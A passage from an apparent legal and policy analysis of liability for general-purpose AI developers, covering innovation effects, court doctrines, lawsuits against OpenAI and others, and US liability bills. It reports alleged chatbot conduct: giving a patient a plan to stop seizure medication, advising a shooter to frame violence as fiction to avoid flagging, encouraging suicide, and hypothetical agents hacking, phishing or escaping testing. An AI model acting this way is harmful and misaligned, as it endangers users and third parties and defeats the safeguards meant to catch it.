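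The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. A company that pauses work on one type of hip implant for that long can still work on other devices. An AI developer that puts the same model into nearly everything it sells might find it much harder to limit the disruption to one product.

Galasso and Luo also describe why a company might delay redesigning its product during a lawsuit. The redesign may give the plaintiff evidence that the old design was defective, although states differ in whether they allow such evidence. Lawyers therefore advise companies to think carefully before changing a product. AI developers correct their models far more often than device makers redesign implants, so similar advice could delay many more safety improvements.

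### Limits on liability for aircraft and vaccines

Congress has sometimes decided that liability was endangering an industry. U.S. makers of small aircraft delivered about 18,000 planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Viscusi found that moderate liability encourages research, but he also believes that rising liability costs nearly ended production of private planes. He cites a 1990 report that found the United States had fallen a decade behind Europe in developing contraceptives, partly because of liability costs.

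The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986, then started again. But production never came close to its level in the 1970s. High fuel prices and a large stock of used planes had also hurt sales, so liability was probably only one cause of the decline.

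The Act may even have improved safety. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that planes became less likely to have an accident once they passed the age at which the manufacturer's liability ended. They think owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect to recover damages from the manufacturer. Limiting liability would not have this effect on strangers who have no control over an AI agent, and the Act still lets people who were not on the plane sue.

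The Act also protects manufacturers only after a design has been flying for many years, by which time any serious defect has probably appeared. Frontier AI developers often replace a model within a year or two. The Act is therefore a poor precedent for exempting a new model whose dangers nobody yet understands.

Vaccines fit Ramakrishnan's argument about outside benefits much better, because vaccinating a child also protects other people, who pay the manufacturer nothing. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several manufacturers to leave the American market, and prices rose steeply. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a compensation fund financed by a small tax on each dose. Injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, but they can receive compensation from it without proving that anyone was careless.

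Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that the protection revived the market, research flourished, and prices partly stabilised. In a 2004 study, the economist Amy Finkelstein associated three policies, including the 1986 Act, with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies expanded the use of vaccines and had nothing to do with liability, so the figure does not measure the effect of the Act alone.

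The vaccine compensation scheme relies on knowledge that isn't available for AI. Regulators have tested and approved every vaccine before use. The scheme also lists the injuries linked to each vaccine and the period within which each should appear, and an applicant whose injury matches the list generally doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Nobody could write a similar list for an AI agent that may invent a new kind of fraud.

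A narrower fund might still work where the injuries are familiar. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal scheme for certain kinds of AI, modelled on workers' compensation, which pays injured workers regardless of fault. The scheme would replace state tort claims for the harms it covered. Logue would leave financial and legal AI under existing law, because the developer or adviser may be able to prevent careless advice most cheaply.

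### How much of this applies to AI

Nobody seems to have measured how liability affects research at AI or software companies. The studies of other products are the best available guide, but each measures research, patents or applications for approval, and none shows whether society gained or lost overall.

The encouraging results depend on companies knowing how to make their products safer. A surgeon who fears being sued can buy a better instrument because an engineer knows how to design one. An AI developer may spend more on safety research and still find nothing that works. Viscusi and Moore's results therefore make it plausible that liability would increase safety research, but they provide little evidence about whether that research would succeed.

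The implant study is more worrying because the suppliers were in a similar position to AI developers. They sold one general-purpose material to many industries, could not easily predict the harm, and had small customers that might go bankrupt and leave them to pay the damages. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. For example, a company that earns $2 million from medical start-ups and expects to pay $3 million in lawsuits over their products would do best to stop selling to them, even if the start-ups' patients gain $50 million.

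DuPont also differs from an AI developer because it did not design the jaw implants and could do little to make them safer except refuse to sell its material. An AI developer trains the model, decides how it behaves and often runs it on its own servers. Exempting DuPont from liability did little to reduce safety, but exempting an AI developer could excuse the company best able to prevent the harm. The cases are much more alike when a hospital has badly modified a sound model, and Ramakrishnan also thinks the original developer should not be strictly liable in that situation.

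The effect on innovation also depends on the amount of liability. Courts have so far made AI developers pay very little for injuries, so if AI follows the pattern that Viscusi and Moore found, a moderate increase would be more likely to encourage research than to reduce it. Weil's punitive damages, which could reach $2 billion after a $10 million accident, might be large enough to reduce research. But if the jury's estimate of the risk were right, some of the projects stopped by the damages would be too dangerous to continue.

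In a theoretical model of AI products that harm outsiders, Chen and colleagues show that making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can leave society better off, even when it reduces research. The higher payment discourages developers from giving their systems too much autonomy.

### Whether rules or approvals would cost less

Weil argues that, for any given reduction in risk, regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would. The earlier example of the ten developers supports this claim, since the uniform rule made the safer half buy a precaution they did not need. Rules also give companies little reason to look for better precautions once they comply.

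This overlooks the benefits that developers cannot collect. In the example of the system that causes $50 million of harm and the $5 million safeguard that prevents $20 million of it, strict liability leads the developer to hold the system back. If a rule instead requires the safeguard and the developer isn't liable for the remaining harm, the developer releases the system and makes $25 million, and society is $35 million better off. The system still causes $30 million of harm that withholding it would have avoided, but the rule prevents the other $20 million and keeps all of the benefits.

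But the regulator has to know that the safeguard works. If the safeguard does nothing, the rule wastes $5 million on every system. The rule would also allow the release of the system that causes $90 million of harm. Even with the safeguard, that system would cause $70 million of harm, and releasing it would leave society $5 million worse off.

Under prior approval, a regulator could reject that system and accept the useful one. But before release, it would have to estimate the outside benefits, the risk, and the effect of the safeguard. Waiting for a decision also has a cost. Suppose the useful system would produce its $20 million net gain evenly over two years, before a better model replaced it. A six-month review would lose a quarter of that gain, or $5 million, even if the regulator made the right decision.

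Weil says the strict regulation that followed a 1974 law almost entirely stifled nuclear power in the United States, even though the Price-Anderson Act limited operators' liability. A cap on liability therefore does not guarantee innovation if the government makes up for it with heavy regulation.

Chen and colleagues' findings on the most extreme risks are less favourable to Weil. In their model, a well-designed liability rule can lead developers to do the right research on ordinary risks, but not the right research aimed specifically at preventing a large-scale disaster, because no developer could pay for the full harm. Rules that limit the danger directly can work better in that case.

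## How courts decide what a developer of general-purpose AI owes to others

How much liability discourages useful AI depends on how broadly courts define a developer's duties, which they have only begun to do. People use the same model to write software, ask about medicines, discuss their troubles and run errands online, so the harms its developer might foresee and the precautions the developer might take have no natural limit.

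Two families sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026, and neither has proved its case. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the death of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy whose parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her seizure medicine. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Habib's parents blame his suicide partly on months of conversations with ChatGPT that began with a question about Stoic philosophy.

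Wan's parents rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Under these rules, users cannot override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. The parents argue that prescription advice deserved an equally firm limit. A jury would hear about one patient whom that limit might have saved. But OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and the limit would also affect many of them.

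Courts could judge a specialised system by comparing it with people who do the same job, but Ramakrishnan explains why this works badly for general-purpose models. If a house burns down because the AI assistant running it malfunctioned, courts have no obvious group of people or machines to compare the assistant with. The comparison may fail even in medicine. Once nearly all doctors use the same model, its error rate becomes the profession's error rate, and the model can never fall below the standard.

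### Foreseeability and other people's crimes

Developers usually don't have to pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen. A criminal's decision to misuse a product can also be an intervening cause, which breaks the legal link between the developer's carelessness and the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts now tend to treat misuse as an intervening cause only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies often warn that criminals may misuse their models, so they will find it hard to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

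But courts apply foreseeability flexibly, and they sometimes call a harm unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. Some have also protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such suits would be bad for society. States differ on whether gun makers can be liable for mass shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues think they could differ just as much on AI.

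Courts are often less forgiving when a defendant fails to protect something very dangerous from theft. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft by someone who might use it to kill. He thinks the same reasoning requires developers to take care to prevent theft of a dangerous model's weights.

A federal court in Florida may soon have to apply these rules to a chatbot. A gunman attacked Florida State University in April 2025, and one plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).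 That argument is strongest if the gunman could have found the same facts in a library and never mentioned his purpose to ChatGPT. In late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

### The duty to warn and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

People ordinarily have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's highest court held that the psychologist's special relationship with the patient created a duty to take reasonable care to protect her. California later limited therapists' liability by statute to cases where a patient makes a serious threat against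 a reasonably identifiable victim.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content but did not tell the police. She then opened a second account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure to report her.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and its leaders refused. OpenAI says it concluded that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral. By November it faced 41 suits from families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) ("OpenAI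 asked a judge to dismiss 41 suits over the shooting"), OpenAI argues that *Tarasoff* does not apply because neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also says that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

If that is right, the plaintiffs may have trouble even if the court compares OpenAI to a therapist, because a California therapist might not be liable without an identifiable victim. British Columbia points out that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public (Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but being allowed to call the police does not mean OpenAI had a duty to do so.

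The plaintiffs have a better argument based on what ChatGPT told the shooter. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* relays a report by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged again. A company owes a duty not to injure people through its own product, even if it has no special relationship with the victim. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that these replies contributed to the shooting.

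A duty to report would also produce false alarms. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are planning a killing. A filter catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. It flags 900 planners and about 100,000 harmless people, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users is dangerous. Police could not investigate them all, and many innocent people would lose their privacy. This objection is weaker when trained reviewers have read a conversation and found the threat credible, which is what the plaintiffs say happened here.

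A duty that begins only when an employee reads an alarming conversation would give developers a reason not to read users' conversations. A court could avoid this by asking what a careful developer would have discovered, but it would then have to decide how closely a developer should watch its users.

British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Courts may treat that cost as a purely financial loss, which is harder to recover. American courts have also often refused to make wrongdoers repay governments for emergency services. Students who survived without physical injury have a stronger claim, because many states allow compensation for emotional harm to people who were in immediate physical danger.

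No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT logs with limited redactions. She described ChatGPT's responses as "a central issue" (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). On 17 December she is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia. If she grants it, California courts may never decide whether OpenAI had a duty to report.

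A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, saying that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May. The order did not decide whether OpenAI owed her damages. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim for negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. This doctrine is less demanding for a developer than a duty to find unknown criminals, because it concerns users the company knows or should know are dangerous.

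### Industry custom

Courts treat a departure from common industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats without working radios, they can also require more than common practice. Both approaches are harder to apply to chatbots. There was no settled practice for when a chatbot company should call the police, and OpenAI strengthened its own rules only after the shooting.

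In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information that Walters was accused of embezzlement. One of the court's reasons was that Walters had not shown what a careful company would have done differently. The court refused to find OpenAI negligent merely for offering a system that makes mistakes. The ruling supports Weil's prediction that courts will look for a specific missing precaution.

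Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra penalties after a catastrophe for a developer that had not used a precaution that at least one comparable developer used. A single careful company could then raise the standard for the others. The penalty would apply only if the omission plausibly helped cause the catastrophe, so there would still be disputes over precautions whose value is unproven.

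### Product or service

If a model counts as a product, victims can claim that its design was defective as well as that its developer was careless. The most important ruling on this so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. She let most of the case proceed but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Because the parties have agreed to settle, an appeals court will probably never review the decision.

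Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan notes that a Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as one in 2025. In 2023 a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, though she allowed negligence claims against them. Plaintiffs can win even when a court does not treat the software as a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, although the court had not extended product liability to them.

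Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to stop asking whether software is tangible. She would classify AI as a product because it can cause grave harm on a massive scale. She also argues that a manufacturer's duties continue after sale and can cover dangers that other people add. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that companies could have to warn about asbestos parts that the US Navy had added to their equipment. Sharkey compares the asbestos to child abuse images that someone else uses to retrain an image generator. But the Court was applying maritime law and limited the duty to equipment that required the dangerous part, whereas an image generator works without abuse images.

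Ramakrishnan is less enthusiastic about product liability because it focuses the jury on a finished design, and developers discover a model's weights through training rather than design them in the usual sense. He accepts that a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can count as design. A failure to test the model or monitor its users is harder to describe as design. The claim that OpenAI should have called the police, for example, has little to do with ChatGPT's design.

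Product liability also covers only things that a company sells or distributes commercially. It therefore excludes a model that is stolen or that escapes while the developer is using it internally, and probably also one that the developer publishes for free with no commercial motive. Negligence can cover all of these, which is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring it.

### Free speech and Section 230

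Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post. It fits chatbots poorly because the developer's own model writes the answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but his remark was not a ruling.

The social media cases offer plaintiffs a way around the defence even where users supply the content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes an order of 9 June 2026 that upheld the verdict against Meta and YouTube. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design harmed the plaintiff regardless of what anyone posted there. She rejected the companies' First Amendment defence on similar grounds. Meta expects to win on appeal, and the law will remain unsettled until higher courts rule.

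The distinction between design and content is harder to apply to a chatbot because its words usually cause the harm, so the First Amendment is the more serious obstacle to liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because it feared discouraging authors. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article from the free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that broad liability would similarly lead developers to block useful answers about medicine, chemicals or home repairs. It cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

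In *Garcia*, Conway was not ready to treat chatbot output as protected speech. Harrison Dupré, in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*, quotes her finding that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Dinçer (2025), in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, reads the decision more broadly, to mean that the First Amendment does not protect the output because no speaker intended a message. Dinçer works for a group that helped bring the suit, and a ruling so early in a case does not settle the question.

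FIRE accepts that the First Amendment may not protect all of a model's functions equally. A general answer about mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, while an agent that empties a bank account is not expressing anything. A 25-day plan for one patient to stop her medicine falls somewhere between the two. Courts will probably have to decide use by use what is protected, so even with this defence they must still deal with the many different uses of a general-purpose model.

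Defamation law already has rules for harmful speech. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google to proceed over false claims by its AI, including that he had a criminal record. Starbuck alleges that the AI produced a figure of 2,843,917 for the number of people to whom it had given false statements about him, and Google replied that this figure was also unreliable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that Delaware requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable at this stage, so the decision is weak evidence of who will win.

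### Three cases

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three ways in which a general-purpose model might cause harm. The table applies the rules above to each.

| | Careless development | Autonomous misbehaviour | Intentional misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A computer worm that a model wrote during testing escapes and damages millions of machines | A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts | A criminal uses a model with poor safeguards to create a destructive worm |
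| Does someone else's crime come between the developer and the harm? | No | No | Yes, but in many states this matters only if it was unforeseeable |
| Main loss | Property damage | Money | Property damage |
| Could product liability apply? | No, because nobody has sold or distributed the model | Yes, if the court treats software as a product | Yes, if the missing safeguard is a design defect |

In 2024, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors thought the developer was plausibly liable in all three cases. Ramakrishnan has since shown that the claim over the bank accounts may be weak because the loss is purely financial.

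The escaped worm is the easiest case for victims, since the developer was running the model and could have isolated it better. But recovery here also depends on the type of loss. If the worm enters a company's systems without damaging them, the company may still spend a lot investigating. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that unwanted electronic messages were not a trespass to Intel's computers because they neither damaged the computers nor impaired how they worked. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law would not compensate a company for investigating a worm that did no damage.

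In the misuse case, the victim has to show that the criminal could not have made the worm without this model, or could not have made it with a properly protected version. This becomes harder as more companies publish models with similar abilities. If the criminal could have used any of five models, each developer can argue that the criminal could have made the worm with one of the other four.

### Ramakrishnan's proposals

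Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that behave in ways that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did the same. The four hundred victims of identity theft could then sue for their financial losses, though they would still have to prove carelessness and causation. The duty would also help a shopper locked in a store by a malfunctioning AI security agent, because tort law now generally protects people only from intentional false imprisonment.

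Ramakrishnan rejects broader duties because they would cover too much. If developers had to avoid causing any severe emotional distress, users who had grown attached to an old model could sue when the company retired it. If everyone had to avoid enabling fraud, a programming teacher could be sued if a student became a scammer. A developer whose AI agent commits fraud is more closely connected to the fraud than the teacher is, because the developer made the agent. Ramakrishnan adds that many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and that courts have created new duties before, as they did for privacy, when the law fell behind ordinary ideas of right and wrong.

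Some plaintiffs already rely on criminal law. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight of them, five of which concern deaths. Four rely on negligence per se, a rule that treats breaking a safety law as carelessness. The law they cite makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. OpenAI can answer that none of its employees deliberately encouraged a suicide. Ramakrishnan's duty would avoid this difficulty, because the court would compare the model's behaviour with a human crime and then ask only whether the developer had been careless.

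Ramakrishnan's other main proposal is to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. The victim would not need expert evidence of what the developer did wrong, which he thinks would help victims who cannot find experts willing to testify against the leading labs. The developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care. A malfunction might mean behaviour that would be seriously unlawful in a human, or behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. Encouraging a user to kill himself would qualify under either definition.

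The proposal extends an old doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which applies to accidents that ordinarily happen because someone was negligent. Whether AI malfunctions fit that description depends on how much care reduces them. Suppose careful developers' AI agents handle 8 million tasks and commit one theft per million, while careless developers' agents handle 2 million and commit three per million. Careless developers then account for only 6 of the 14 thefts, so a theft alone does not show that the developer was probably careless. If their agents committed twenty thefts per million, careless developers would account for 40 of 48, and it would be sound to infer carelessness from a theft.

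When nobody knows how much care helps, a jury cannot tell which of these situations it is in. If it infers carelessness anyway, careful developers will sometimes pay, much as they would under strict liability. Ramakrishnan may accept this in extreme cases, since he says he is open to strict liability for egregious behaviour, such as confirming the delusions of an obviously psychotic user.

### Guidance for judges, and what developers can know now

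Two expert bodies are trying to make the law clearer. The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. It chose to write principles, which recommend rules to courts and legislatures, because there were too few decisions to summarise in one of its *Restatements*. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, consulted on a draft statement of how English law deals with harm from AI. The taskforce took the view that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. The people who build or use the system can still be liable for their own negligence. Neither document binds judges, though English courts have relied on the taskforce's earlier statement about cryptocurrency.

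Deciding one case at a time suits a technology whose uses nobody can list. No legislator would have thought to regulate conversations about Stoicism, for example. The court in Wan's case can consider prescription advice without writing rules for every other use of ChatGPT. The court can also use evidence that did not exist when OpenAI released the model.

Courts have made few decisions about what a developer of general-purpose AI owes to others. Most rulings so far decide only whether a case may continue, where and when to hear it, or which documents to release. In April 2026 a federal judge let two suits over the same murder-suicide proceed at the same time, one on behalf of the man who killed his mother and one on behalf of the mother. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the judge's reasoning that encouraging self-harm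 and encouraging harm to others may be different issues. Neither suit has yet led to a decision on what OpenAI owed to either victim.

Developers can safely assume they must take care to prevent bodily injury from dangers their own staff have noticed. They are much less sure whether they must report a dangerous user, pay for purely financial losses, or be held liable when a criminal uses accurate information from their AI. More research would not settle these questions, because they are choices about who should bear a loss. For example, even before anyone knows how to build a chatbot that never encourages violence, a legislature could decide when a chatbot company must call the police.

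## How legislatures write duties of care for powerful AI systems

A legislature that wants to settle such questions in advance has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover and what a developer must have done wrong. Some wordings require lawmakers to know a lot about how dangerous AI is or which precautions work, while others require almost no such knowledge. Most of the measures below are proposals, but California has enacted AB 316, SB 53 and SB 813, and the European Union has adopted a new directive on defective products. Congress has passed none of the federal bills, and any still pending on 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins.

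### Which companies the law covers

Many drafters set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A Rhode Island bill of 2025 used the same two figures. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives uses the same operations threshold. Utah's HB 286, which failed in the state Senate after the White House opposed it, also used that threshold.

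Lawmakers can set a threshold for training computation without knowing much, as long as they believe that models with more training tend to be more dangerous. But the threshold quickly becomes outdated. Suppose it is 10²⁶ operations, and better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. A model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today is covered, but in two years an equally dangerous model will need only about 2 × 10²⁵ and will not be. A cost threshold has a similar problem. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million today and the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year, the same training will cost $34 million in three years. A developer could then use almost 3 × 10²⁶ operations without reaching a $100 million threshold.

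From 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the number of training operations used to decide which models the bill covered. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so.

Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold spares start-ups, but a system's revenue has little to do with how dangerous it is. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Read literally, this excludes every newly released system, because it would have no revenue from the previous year. Its sponsors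 introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, but the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not apply to a similar intrusion.

Anthropic's proposed framework would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover a lab that keeps its best models for internal use and earns little from them.

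A law can also define the models it covers by what they can do. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill to ban superintelligence whose criteria include the ability to enter secured systems without permission and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the AI down. A definition like this does not go out of date when training gets cheaper, but it requires lawmakers to know which abilities are dangerous and someone to have a reliable test for them.

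The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) sets no threshold for coverage. It covers any software that uses algorithms to make or assist predictions, recommendations or decisions, which could include a spam filter. Such broad coverage would be a serious fault in a law requiring safety tests, because thousands of harmless products would need testing. It matters less in a liability law, because a company owes nothing if its spam filter injures nobody. Lawmakers who rely on liability alone therefore don't need to set a threshold or know in advance which models are dangerous.

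### Which harms count

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, and other harms of comparable gravity.

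To write this definition, legislators had to specify which disasters they feared, but they did not have to say how likely those disasters were. Courts would have decided which risks were unreasonable. The bill required them to consider how a developer's safety plan compared with those of other companies building similarly powerful models, so it relied partly on industry custom.

Only public officials could have enforced the duty. For a first violation that caused harm, the penalty could not have exceeded 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million, or 2 percent of the smallest property loss that counted as critical. The attorney general could also have sought damages, which would have been a much larger threat.

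The high threshold left out many serious losses. If an agent stole $2,000 from each of 100,000 people, the total loss of $200 million would be well below the threshold for critical harm. The victims could still bring ordinary tort claims, but would face the usual rule against recovering purely financial losses.

A monetary threshold is harder to apply before any harm has happened than in a damages suit, where the court can add up the losses. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft federal bill under which the government could block a model only if it foreseeably threatened, in the near future, to do over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly injure over 50 people. SB 53 uses similar figures to define catastrophic risk. If one expert thought a cyberattack would cost $600 million and another thought it would cost $3 billion, a judge would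 have to choose between them before deciding whether the government could act.

The AI LEAD Act defines harm much more broadly, to include financial and reputational injury, as well as emotional distress that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The four hundred victims of identity theft could therefore sue for their lost money, although they would still have to prove the rest of their case. Congress could make this change without knowing how likely AI fraud is, because the change only determines who bears the loss.

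### Reasonable care, defects and recklessness

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let victims sue a developer in federal court for failing to take reasonable care in designing an AI system. The bill's definition of "design" includes training, testing, and unexpected behaviours that appear in the finished system. This definition largely answers Ramakrishnan's objection that developers do not design a model's weights in the usual sense.

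Under the Act, the victim usually has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. She would therefore need to know which precautions work, even though Congress would not. In the earlier example of the monitor that might do nothing, she could not point to a design that would probably have protected her. The Act makes an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, and lets a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause.

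The Act also contains a claim for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to people. A developer would be strictly liable under this claim, even if it had taken all possible care. The drafters attached the alternative-design requirement to the claim about reasonable care, and did not define "defective condition". Courts would have to decide whether victims could use the strict claim to avoid proving an alternative design. If they could, uncertainty about precautions would matter much less. Neither the strict claim nor the alternative-design test fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face very well, because both depend on the product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it.

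Other legislators have borrowed the approach. A discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn contains the same exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* is a similar state bill. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2025) lists no later action.

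Hawley returned to the subject after the break-ins of 2026. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that intent is hard to prove under hacking laws and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). The next day Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which bases liability on fault instead.

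According to MeriTalk's summary, the bill would extend the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would face criminal as well as civil liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said that the heads of AI companies could go to prison. The threat of prison is a good reason to require fault, since few people would want to jail an engineer for harm no one could have prevented.

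Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so an operator who sincerely believes that an agent is safe would probably escape liability, however mistaken the belief. The bill's standard for developers is stricter, because the words "had reason to know" cover some developers that chose not to test their agents. Senators would not have to estimate how often agents will hack, but a court would have to decide which safeguards were reasonable. That is manageable when the missing safeguard is disconnecting a network cable, and much harder when it is a way of training agents not to break out.

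Representative Lori Trahan has drafted another proposal, the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that AI agents cause, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### Strict liability when the user is innocent

Rhode Island's SB 358, the bill Weil helped design, avoids the question of safeguards. Its House counterpart is the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). Weil illustrates this approach with a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails, which trick people into revealing personal information, and then steals their identities and hides what it has done. The table applies the House bill's conditions to one of the agent's victims.

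| Condition for strict liability | The phishing agent |
|---|---|
| Training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million | Met, if the agent runs on a frontier model |
| The victim was not using the model | Met, since she only received an email |
| The model caused her injury | Met, if she can trace the email to it |
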